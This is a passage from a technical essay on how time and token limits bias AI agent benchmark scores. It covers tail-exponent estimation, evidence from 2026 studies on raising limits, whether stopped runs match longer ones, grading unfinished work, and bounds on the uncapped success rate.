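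These figures are rough and describe the cheapest successful run by any agent, not an ordinary run. Still, they suggest that differences in task length alone would not produce a tail as heavy as the 0.7 in the worked example. Variation between runs would make the tail heavier only if that variation had a heavier tail itself.

### Checking one's own data

An evaluator can start by plotting the proportion of runs longer than t against t, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, while exponential and log-normal tails bend downwards. The bias in a score depends only on the successful runs, so those runs need a separate plot.

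The Hill estimator turns the slope into a number. The evaluator picks a threshold u, takes every run longer than u and divides the number of these runs by the sum of ln(T/u). The formula needs an adjustment if a limit stopped some of them. Gomes and colleagues derived one because they had stopped their solvers at a cutoff, usually a million backtracks. For a fixed limit b, a similar estimate is

α ≈ d / (sum of ln(T/u) over the d runs that ended + m × ln(b/u)),

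where d is the number of runs that ended between u and b, and m is the number of timeouts.

In the worked example, with 1,000 runs, u = 37 minutes and b = 100 minutes, about 321 runs end between u and b and 319 time out. The formula gives 0.7 on average, with a typical error of 0.04. The estimate is about 2.3 if the evaluator leaves out the timeouts and 1.4 if they are treated as runs that ended at exactly 100 minutes, so both methods make the tail look much lighter than it is.

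Even the correct formula relies on the power law continuing past the limit. Of 100 runs, only about 64 last longer than 37 minutes. Between 37 and 100 minutes, an exponential curve through the same two end points differs from the power law by at most 6 percentage points, which is about the random error for 64 runs. The curves differ by much more past the limit, where there is no data. Of the runs that last longer than 37 minutes, the power law predicts that 10% would still be going at 1,000 minutes, and the exponential predicts about one in 40,000.

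Many published run lengths have this problem. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that RepairAgent stops after 40 rounds and OpenHands after 100. In *SWE-Master* (2026), reinforcement learning moved an agent's run lengths towards its turn limit, with a peak at 120 to 140 turns. Even a generous limit may still cut runs off. In *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026), a standard solver left 34 of 100 problems unsolved after 24 hours, though many of the problems were chosen to be hard.

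The estimate also depends on the threshold. On METR's tasks, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets 1.31 with a threshold of four hours but 0.52 with one hour. An evaluator should therefore try several thresholds and test whether a log-normal fits just as well. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) tests the fit for how often agents access items in memory, first against simulated data and then against a log-normal. Two of three runs pass the first test clearly and one narrowly fails, but a power law with a cutoff fits all three better than the log-normal.

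### Runs that never end

Some runs would never end by themselves. In one condition tested by McFadyen and colleagues, the agent is told only that its answer has been saved, and is then prompted to improve it or try something else. The run continues until the tokens run out or a second model judges that at least three submissions in a row are equivalent. T is infinite here because of the evaluation's design, not because a tool hangs or the agent gets stuck.

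Runs that never end can make the distribution of run lengths look heavy-tailed. Suppose that 5% of runs never end and the lengths of the rest are exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 minutes. Then 6.7% of runs are still going after 200 minutes and 5.0% after 400. On logarithmic axes, the slope between these points corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, which implies a heavier tail than in the worked example, even though the runs that end have no heavy tail. At longer times, the curve flattens out at 5%.

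A run that would never end can't succeed under any time limit, so evaluators should record why each run stopped and count runs stuck on hung tools or endless repetition separately from those still making progress. The counts will be imperfect, because an agent that has repeated itself 50 times may still try something new on the next attempt. They are still useful, because a never-ending run always uses its whole limit, which also affects how much running time random limits require.

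## What happened to scores when evaluators raised the limits?

An evaluator can measure part of the bias directly by letting agents run longer and counting the extra successes. Several groups published such experiments in 2026, and the gains ranged from almost nothing to at least 25 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from the tasks, but much of it comes from how tight the old limit was and what else the evaluators changed when they raised it.

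### Reading every limit from one set of long runs

McFadyen and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks. They tested six models on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro for software, FrontierMath for mathematics, HealthBench for medicine, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. They also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with ten models and one with five, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model had five runs per task, or ten on the five main benchmarks, where they tried two versions of the test.

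They did not repeat the experiment at each limit. They let every run use up to a high limit, between 5 million and 100 million tokens, and noted when it first reached a correct answer. From these records they could calculate what the score would have been under any lower limit. The result is a cumulative success curve. If κ_i is the number of tokens that run i had used when it first submitted a correct answer, and infinite if it never did, then

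S(t) = (number of runs with κ_i ≤ t) / (number of runs).

S(t) estimates p_b for b = t, so the curve gives the score at every limit up to the one the evaluator used. HealthBench gives partial credit, so each of its runs counts with its best score from the moment it reaches that score.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example makes 100 runs with a limit of 100 minutes and another 100 with a limit of 1,000 minutes. The expected difference in scores is 9.6 points, but its typical random error is 7 points, so the evaluator could easily miss it. If the evaluator instead calculates both scores from the same 100 long runs, the difference is the share of runs that succeed between 100 and 1,000 minutes. The typical error falls to 3 points, and the evaluator needs only one set of runs. Using the long runs for both scores assumes that the agent would have done the same things in the first 100 minutes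 under the shorter limit.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the usual limit to measure how much a higher one adds to scores, but it was hard to find. Of the 61 sources they checked, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. For benchmarks that limit time or turns, they counted the tokens their own runs had used by that limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Old limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
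|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the limit rose. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points, but its limit rose by only 37%, so its gain per tenfold increase in the limit is almost as large as FrontierMath's. By McFadyen and colleagues' own measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

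HealthBench is the opposite case. Its limit rose more than 600-fold and the score hardly moved. All six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a timeout at that point costs almost nothing. (The published limits for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam count only output tokens, while the new ones count everything, so the true increases are somewhat smaller than they appear.)

The two large gains are uncertain. The paper reports them as averages over models, 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points, so some models gained far more than others. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is equivalent to solving 1.4 more of them. On that benchmark, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. If this pattern is typical, a fixed limit lowers the scores of newer models more, and a chart of scores over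 time will understate progress.

### More tokens and more chances to answer

Not all of these gains are due to the higher limit. An ordinary benchmark accepts one answer per run, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and kept prompting the agent for another. In one version of the test, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so that long runs would fit in the model's memory.

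Accepting any correct answer instead of only the first added 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14 on HealthBench, 10 on Terminal-Bench and 6 on FrontierMath. On HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, these gains are far larger than those from the higher limit, so most of the useful second attempts there must happen within the usual limit, and an evaluator could get most of the benefit by changing only the submission rule.

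Telling the agent whether its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where raising the limit added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and guess again, but few people who ask an expert question could give it that feedback. On FrontierMath, the gain was about the same either way (11.9 and 11.4 points). Even the runs without feedback were scored more generously than an ordinary test, because a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored those runs by their first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, but the findings about longer limits did not change.

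The same number of tokens can also be split across several short runs. On Terminal-Bench, a single run of 10 million tokens succeeded 66% of the time on average, while at least one of ten runs of 1 million tokens succeeded 72% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 42% and 61%. These comparisons don't measure p, because they give the agent ten chances instead of one. They matter to someone who can recognise a success, such as an attacker who can tell whether they got into a system. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, presumably because a tenth of the tokens was not enough to finish.

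### Two answers for Terminal-Bench

The small gain on Terminal-Bench seems to conflict with what Buchanan and colleagues found on version 2.1. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with Terminus-2, the benchmark's slower baseline harness, than with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Allowing up to 32 times the usual time closed most of that gap, and it cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. More time should not have lowered the Codex scores, so GPT-5.4 mini must have gained at least 25 points with Terminus-2.

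The two studies started from different limits, which explains most of the conflict between their results. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a separate time limit for each task. McFadyen and colleagues put these limits at between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and converted them into a range of 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. They measured their 1.3-point gain from the top of that range, which is already much more generous than the limit on most tasks. Buchanan and colleagues instead multiplied each task's own limit, so a 15-minute task could run for up to eight hours.

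Starting from a lower limit also gives a larger gain with McFadyen and colleagues' approach. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, apparently in the same runs. It does not say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase, but either would be far more than 1.3 points.

The two experiments also limited different things. McFadyen and colleagues used one harness and no overall time limit, so they could not have seen the differences in speed that explain much of Buchanan and colleagues' result.

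The studies also scored runs differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful from its first correct answer, so successes came earlier and there was less to gain from a higher limit. Buchanan and colleagues graded whatever was on the computer when the agent finished or ran out of time. This was more lenient than the usual rule, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. If they had marked every timeout as a failure, scores under the usual limits would have been lower and the gain from extra time probably larger.

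Agents still failed many tasks with 32 times the usual limit. Buchanan and colleagues published full curves of success rate against the limit for six combinations of model and harness. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those with the small Qwen models, but every curve had flattened before reaching 100%. These curves count a task as solved if at least one of several runs succeeds, so the success rate of a single run would be lower.

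A faulty task can also look like one that allows too little time, because the agent may keep looking for an answer that the grader will never accept. On one task, which asks for a program that works in two languages, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests without changing the time limit.

### When a second limit takes over

Raising one limit can fail to improve scores, or even lower them, if another limit then stops the run. In an experiment with the number puzzle 2048, for example, an agent tried several moves in parallel and submitted its result when it had used up its rounds. It played 100 games at each of four round limits, first with a 300-second deadline and then without one. A game that missed the deadline scored zero, regardless of its progress.

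| Limit on rounds | Average score without a deadline | Average score with a 300-second deadline | Games that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 315 | 271 | 0% |
| 54 | 604 | 603 | 0% |
| 72 | 913 | 97 | 82% |
| 108 | 1,102 | 125 | 85% |

Without the deadline, the average score rose with every increase in rounds. With the deadline, increasing the rounds from 54 to 72 reduced the average from 603 to 97. An evaluator who saw only the second set of results might conclude that the agent plays worse when it thinks for longer. Letting every game finish would have taken little extra time, since the longest game without a deadline took 623 seconds.

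With 36 rounds, removing the same deadline changed success rates on three navigation tasks by no more than one percentage point, because the agent usually finished in well under a minute.

### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that very high limits can matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, each using its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, many of which had levelled off. AISI says that before November 2025, extra compute rarely changed results because agents lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

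AISI found that the success rate grew by about the same number of points each time the limit doubled. In the worked example, by contrast, doubling the limit from 100 minutes adds 4.6 points, the next doubling adds 2.8 and the one after that 1.7, because every doubling removes the same share of a shrinking bias. A constant gain per doubling means that the lengths of successful runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 5 million and 10 million tokens as between 10 million and 20 million. Constant gains can't continue forever, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. But until they stop, an evaluator can't tell from the curve where they will stop, or how large the remaining bias is.

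McFadyen and colleagues found the same with a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a small system and find hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their other cybersecurity benchmark, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of the five models were still getting further at 100 million tokens.

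Each of these runs is fairly cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average cost was about $10 and the highest was below $60. Irregular paid up to $20 on average for most hard tasks and close to $100 for a few. The evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

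To avoid paying for useless tokens, AISI suggests finding the limit at which the cost per success is lowest. The cost is high under a very tight limit because few runs succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. This is good advice for a buyer, but I don't think it works for estimating p. In the worked example, a limit of about 25 minutes gives the lowest agent time per success, 79 minutes, but the score under that limit is 0.28, less than half the true 0.60.

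### Time horizons

The effect of raising a limit looks larger when evaluators convert success rates into a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve to success rates on its hacking tasks. For the best current models in its July 2026 analysis, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

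The horizon can move this much because success usually declines gradually with task length. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles. If a higher limit adds 28 points on every task, the 80% mark moves by 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven.

A factor of seven is still less than we would expect if the token limit were the only obstacle. In AISI's data, the minimum number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than the time it takes a human, so 20 times the tokens should then let an agent complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The smaller increase suggests that many runs on long tasks fail for other reasons, though both estimates are rough.

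The limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. A forecast based on the lower-limit trend will therefore underestimate progress for someone who can afford the higher limit.

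AISI nevertheless kept the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its regular updates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant limit makes results comparable over time, and that without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Claude Mythos Preview always solved all six, even with the limit.

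The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task AISI measured. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. I therefore trust the direction of the change more than its size.

Some other changes to a test seem to affect scores less than raising the limits does. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after changing both its tasks and its evaluation software, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Based on METR's results, AISI says that very high token limits may not raise scores on all software tasks.

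### Many timeouts and almost no gain

The Cybench result mentioned earlier comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Government institutes from several countries jointly tested two unnamed models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode CTF, an easier set of hacking tasks.

On Cybench, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made a negligible difference to scores, even though the limit stopped more than 70% of model E's runs. E succeeded only about 10% of the time, and about 81% of its failed runs ended at the limit. The success curves for both models had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens.

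We can see why by writing the bias in another way:

p_b − p = −P(T > b) × P(success | T > b).

The bias is the timeout rate multiplied by the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded with more time. In the worked example, these are 32% and 38%, which gives a bias of 12 points. Model E had more than twice as many timeouts, but almost none of those runs would have succeeded within another 2.5 million tokens.

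The worked example also shows that the missing gain was not just bad luck. In that example, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 minutes turns 14% of the timeouts into successes. If the same share of E's timeouts had succeeded, its success rate would have risen from 10% to roughly 20%, and the institutes would have noticed.

Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit did not cause the failures, and suggest that E was using its tokens inefficiently. Their data support this up to 5 million tokens, but E might still have succeeded at 20 or 50 million, where AISI found some successes with other models. Failed runs in their exercise typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so most runs that timed out would have failed anyway, even if the limit also cut off a few slow successes.

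The timeout rate can be misleading in McFadyen and colleagues' data too. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of the runs without feedback used up their tokens. Many of these may already have contained a correct answer, because an agent that doesn't know it has succeeded keeps working. When the harness told the agent it was right and ended the run, only 13% of runs used up their tokens. Those runs had not succeeded, so a higher limit could have added at most 13 percentage points to the success rate, assuming nothing else about the test changed.

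Unlike model E, model F often used a tool that let it give up long before the limit, so only 19% of its failed Cybench runs reached it. A longer limit can't help a run that the agent has already ended. McFadyen and colleagues' harness would have prompted the agent to try again, but that changes the agent as well as the limit, so any extra successes would not show that the old limit had been too short.

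## Is a stopped run just the first part of a longer one?

McFadyen and colleagues used long runs to calculate scores for low limits. To do this, they had to assume the prefix property, which means that a stopped run is exactly the first part of the run that would have happened without the limit.

Agents choose their actions partly at random, so nobody can observe the same run both with and without a limit. In practice, the property requires that the limit not change the probability of anything the agent does before reaching it.

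A stopped run is clearly just the first part of a longer one for the logic solver that Erata and colleagues tested. Their program splits a hard formula into smaller ones. A language model chooses where to split, a standard solver tries each piece, and the program stops after 30 minutes. The model's only input is the current formula, so the time limit can't influence its choices. Erata and colleagues could therefore recompute their results for limits from 5 to 30 minutes without any new runs. The best hand-written splitting rule solved more problems per attempt than their model only at limits of 15 minutes or more.

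A second clock in the same program does affect the search. The solver gets 5 seconds for each piece, and the program splits any piece the solver doesn't finish in that time. A slower machine would leave more pieces unfinished and the whole run would go differently, so the recomputed results are exact only for the machines that produced them.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, apply the same idea to coding agents. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, graded the code as it stood after individual commands, and calculated what each agent would have submitted under various stopping rules. They prove that such calculations are exact if the record is complete and the rule changes nothing before it stops the run. A new prompt, a question to the agent or further training violates the second condition, so the evaluator needs new runs.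 With two runs per task, detecting a 2-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks if both versions come from the same runs, but 1,184 if they come from separate ones, which is more than twice the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Corrections that estimate p from short runs also need the prefix property. Suppose the agent in the worked example works twice as fast when it knows it has 100 minutes, but loses 5% of its successes because it checks its work less. Its score is then 0.57 × (1 − 20^(−0.7)), or 0.50, instead of the 0.48 predicted from the long runs. If it loses 15% of its successes, the score is 0.45. Correcting for the missing long runs could at best recover 0.57 or 0.51, the agent's unlimited success rates at the faster pace, and not the 0.60 it achieves at its normal pace.

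### Agents that know their limit

An agent that knows its limit may skip tests, submit early or save a draft as a precaution. The simplest way to prevent this is not to tell it the limit. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Pro under its official limits of 50 model calls and $2.00 per run. They read the official harness's source code and found no mention of a limit in any prompt. Kimi K2.5 reached 50 calls in 48% of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.3%. When a run reached 50 calls, the harness submitted the changes the agent had made so far.

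Other evaluators found that agents wasted runs when they weren't told how many commands they had used. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents up to 120 commands to add functions to a software library. They changed one harness to include a count of the commands used so far in every command's output. Without this count, they write, agents tended to explore until the limit and submit nothing. This remark about their set-up does not come from a controlled comparison, but the tasks may explain why the two studies differ. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent edits existing code, so it has something to submit as soon as it makes a change. In Ma and colleagues' tasks, the graded file does not exist until the agent writes it, and a missing file fails every test.

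A count of commands used looks the same under every limit. After 30 commands it shows 30 whether the limit is 60 or 120, while a count of commands remaining would show 30 in the first case and 90 in the second. An evaluator can therefore show the agent how many commands it has used and still get the score at 60 commands from runs of 120, as long as the prompt doesn't give the total. The count may change how the agent works, but any change would be the same under both limits.

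How strongly agents react to a limit is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues replaced an instruction to test edge cases with one to submit once the relevant tests passed, costs fell by only 8.4%. They also asked the agent, when its own tests first passed, whether it wanted to submit. It said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its code was already correct in 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on. Agents may respond differently to a deadline than to an instruction to finish, though, and these experiments used an open model with its extended reasoning switched off.

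Knowing about a limit could also change an agent's behavior in ways that the timeout rate does not show. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that carries out small AI research projects, and suggests that the system drops repeated experiments and statistical tests first when steps are scarce. Of 40 runs, 16 lacked required work of this kind, but only three reached the step limit. If the limit caused these omissions, it must mostly have done so by leading the system to ration its steps, rather than by stopping runs. The system may instead neglect statistics regardless of the limit, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

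For this reason, scores recomputed for shorter limits need a warning when the agents may have known the original limit. He et al. recomputed their average success rate for shorter limits, counting only programs that the agent had finished by then, and got 7.24% at 10 minutes and 26.05% at 30, compared with 32.30% at the actual limit of 50. They warn that nobody has tested what agents would do under a real 30-minute deadline. An agent that spent minutes 25 to 35 polishing a working program might have submitted it in time if it had faced that deadline.

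### The same limit on different days

A wall-clock limit stops the agent earlier in its work when the model replies slowly, even if the limit doesn't change the agent's choices. In the worked example, when everything takes 50% longer one day, the agent gets through only as much work in 100 minutes as it normally would in 67, and the score falls from 0.48 to 0.44. More runs on the same day don't remove this error, because they all use the same slow server. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several times of day and several days.

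Raising the time limit can slow the agents down, because more runs may be in progress at once. If those runs share a server, each one waits longer for replies. The first 100 minutes of a longer run would then contain less work than a run stopped at 100 minutes. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the number of simultaneous runs constant.

Anthropic's experiment, published in February 2026, varied computing resources, chiefly memory, so it isn't evidence about time limits. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings with the same Claude model and harness. In the strictest setting, the system shut down the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the memory specified for the task. In the loosest, there was no ceiling. The score was 6 percentage points higher without a ceiling, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

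Most of the drop in errors did not help the score. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the ceiling cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents now being able to install large packages and run memory-intensive tests. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the allowance added only 1.54 points.

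A memory ceiling therefore breaks the prefix property in a way that a hidden time limit does not. It changes which approaches work and ends a run because of something the agent did. The experiment did not vary the time limits, so the 6 points do not measure their effect.

Slow servers don't affect a token limit, but a command can run for six hours without using any tokens. He et al. count active time, which leaves out queues for computing resources and maintenance pauses, though a slow reply from a busy model presumably still counts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) limits only the time that the agent's tools spend running. Agents get two hours of tool time for a chain of 20 programming requests, with no limit on model calls or wall-clock time. This removes the effect of the model's speed, but not that of the machine running the tests. An evaluator who logs tokens,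 tool time and clock time at every step can work out later where each kind of limit would have stopped the run.

### Grading unfinished work

If the evaluator grades the work that stopped runs leave behind, the expected score rises from p_b to

p_b + P(T > b) × P(work is correct at b | T > b).

The second term can be large. In NS and colleagues' tests, 24 of Claude Opus 4.6's 158 successes and 33 of GPT-5.2's 139 came from automatic submission at a limit. Without automatic submission, Opus would have led by 28 tasks out of 266 instead of 19. Roughly half of the Opus runs that reached the limit passed, as did about a third of the GPT-5.2 runs. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that only 11.8% of such runs passed. In the worked example, the score under the 100-minute limit would rise from 0.48 to 0.59 if a third of the stopped runs had correct work, and to 0.64 if half did. Because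 0.64 is higher than p, the agent would later have spoiled some of that work or never submitted it.

Much correct work goes unsubmitted because agents keep working after they solve the task. Yang and colleagues found that after Qwen3.6-27B's code first passes the tests that the agent itself runs, the agent runs another 18 commands, mostly more tests and cleanup. These commands account for 42% of the cost of those runs under the mini-SWE-agent harness and 66% under SWE-agent. In 80% to 87% of these runs under mini-SWE-agent, the agent then submits the code it already had. A limit that stops the agent during this period turns a solved task into a failure unless the evaluator grades the unsubmitted code.

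The extra work is not always useless. Yang and colleagues split the effect of stopping early into three factors:

change in success rate = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of runs that the stopping rule ends early, and u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code afterwards. The last factor, δ, is the net repair per change, or the proportion of changed runs in which wrong code became correct minus the proportion in which correct code became wrong. They tried a rule that stops a run once the same code has passed the agent's tests twice. With Qwen3.6-27B, δ was similar under both harnesses, at 0.07 and 0.08. But the agent would have changed its code in 40% of the stopped runs under SWE-agent and only 10% under mini-SWE-agent, so the rule lowered its success rate by 2.8 points under SWE-agent and 0.3 under mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18. That agent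 broke correct code more often than it repaired wrong code, and stopping it early raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

Agents can lose a lot of correct work over longer projects. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models work through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. The agents repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Each request started a new conversation, so these figures may not apply to a single long run.

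A score that includes unfinished work can therefore fall as the limit rises. To measure this score from long runs, the evaluator has to make a complete copy of the workspace at each limit and grade the copies without showing the agent the results. Yang and colleagues at first left out of their copies the changes that agents had staged in git (marked for the next saved version), which understated some models' success rates by up to 7 points.

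Partial credit makes the stopping point less important. Li and colleagues score each research project against a list of criteria. Three runs reached the step limit. One still met all 12 of its criteria, and Li and colleagues think the limit may have interrupted only the final checks. Another met 10 of 12.

### Pausing and resuming

An evaluator who can pause a run at 100 minutes can decide later whether to continue it. The paused run counts as the first part of an uninterrupted longer run only if it resumes as though the pause had never happened, so the evaluator has to preserve everything that could affect the agent's next action.

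The workspace is the easiest part. It includes installed packages, temporary files and git's records as well as the code. The context is the whole conversation so far, including the results of every command. The model version and settings must also stay the same.

A saved workspace can't replace a lost context. Ma and colleagues started a new conversation for every request but left the agent's earlier code in place. When the request listed the functions that the agent had already written and encouraged it to reuse them, Qwen3.7-plus opened 13.5 files per request and reused 67.8% of the earlier functions that it should have. When the request included no information about its earlier work, it opened 27.7 files and reused 30.0%. The share of requests it solved hardly changed. But an agent that has to read its files again will take longer to finish, which matters when measuring run lengths.

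Running processes are harder to save. The agent may have started a web server or be halfway through training a model, and copying the disk doesn't capture either process. The evaluator has to save the container's memory as well. Some harnesses make this easier. Mini-SWE-agent runs every command in a fresh shell, so shell settings don't carry over from earlier commands, although programs may still be running in the background.

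It may be impossible to preserve the state of outside services when a run is paused. A login can expire, a website can change or a remote job can finish. The agent can also tell from the computer's date that time has passed. Yang and colleagues' agents had no network access, so they would be good candidates for pausing. The Qiushi Engine runs took 9.7 hours on average and up to 54, and some needed outside language models that were unavailable. Pausing such a task overnight could change which experiments are possible. It would be safer to let these runs continue or to simulate the outside services.

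An evaluator can rebuild a run's state, rather than save it, by repeating the recorded commands from the start. Yang and colleagues used this method for some runs and saved copies of the code during others. The result matched the agent's final code in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. They point out that a matching final state doesn't prove every earlier state matched. Commands that depend on the time, chance or a network are most likely to give a different result the second time.

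### Testing known and hidden limits

An evaluator can test the prefix property directly with limits of 100 and 1,000 minutes. For each task, the evaluator randomly assigns runs to four groups: a known limit of 100 minutes, a known limit of 1,000 minutes, and the same two limits hidden from the agent. The groups should run side by side on the same machines so that a slow server affects them all equally. Only behaviour before the shorter limit matters, so the evaluator can save compute by stopping every run at 100 minutes, including those with the longer limit.

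If the property holds, all four groups should behave alike during those 100 minutes, apart from random variation. Comparing only their final scores could miss a difference. One example is the agent that works twice as fast when it knows it has 100 minutes but loses 5% of its successes. At 100 minutes, it has succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 48% for the unhurried agent. Detecting such a small gap would take about 10,000 runs per group. At 30 minutes, the figures are 41% and 32%, and about 500 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator should therefore compare the whole success curve, along with signs of hurry such as the time of the first edit, the number of tests the agent runs and how often it submits early.

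With only a few dozen runs per group, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, and a result for one model may not hold for another. If the two groups with known limits differ, the evaluator can't use runs with a known 1,000-minute limit to calculate the score at 100 minutes, and would have to run the agent separately at each limit or hide the limit. If the two groups with hidden limits differ, the cause is probably in the harness, which might, for example, give each command a fixed share of the total time.

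## Can a capped score be corrected without running longer?

If every run stops at 100 minutes, the evaluator can't work out p from the results, however many runs there are. Suppose two agents behave exactly alike for those 100 minutes, each succeeding on 48% of runs, failing on 20% and still working on the other 32%. If the first agent would never succeed on the unfinished runs and the second always would, their success rates without a limit are 0.48 and 0.80.

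The evaluator's data have the same distribution for both agents, so any estimate from them has the same average for both. That average can't equal both 0.48 and 0.80, so no formula is unbiased for every agent. For at least one of these two, the bias is 0.16 or more, which is half the timeout rate. Reading the transcripts doesn't help, because the two agents' transcripts are also alike up to the limit.

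Any correction needs an assumption about what would have happened after the limit. Without one, the evaluator can still work out a range.

### The lowest and highest possible p

As explained earlier, the score is never higher than p, and the bias is at most the timeout rate. So

p_b ≤ p ≤ p_b + P(T > b).

The upper bound is also one minus the share of runs that the evaluator has seen fail. In the worked example, the bounds at 100 minutes are 0.48 and 0.80, and a longer limit brings them together:

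| Limit b | Lowest possible p | Highest possible p | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 0.32 | 1.00 | 68 |
| 100 min | 0.48 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 300 min | 0.54 | 0.69 | 15 |
| 1,000 min | 0.58 | 0.64 | 6 |
| 10,000 min | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 |

The gap shrinks as slowly as the bias does. Narrowing it to 5 points would take a limit of about 1,400 minutes, almost a day per run. The bounds also have random error, which with 100 runs and the 100-minute limit is typically 0.05 for the lower bound and 0.04 for the upper one.

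Bounds also show when two agents can't be ranked by ability. The agent that is equally able but three times slower has a lower bound of 0.34 at 100 minutes and an upper bound of 1.00, because none of its failures end that early. This range contains the faster agent's whole range, so the evaluator can't tell which agent is more able.

Some real benchmarks have few enough timeouts to bound the score without a limit fairly closely. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops each run after five hours and grades whatever files the agent has left. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit. They averaged 20.7 points out of 100, and the others averaged 33.2. With more time, the stopped runs could at best all have scored 100 and at worst, if the agents ruined their work, all have scored 0. The average without a limit would therefore be between 31.9 and 35.7, compared with the measured 32.7. In the hardest tier, 6.4%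 of runs reached the limit and the others averaged only 7.0, so the range is 6.6 to 13.0. Even a low timeout rate can leave room for a low score to almost double.

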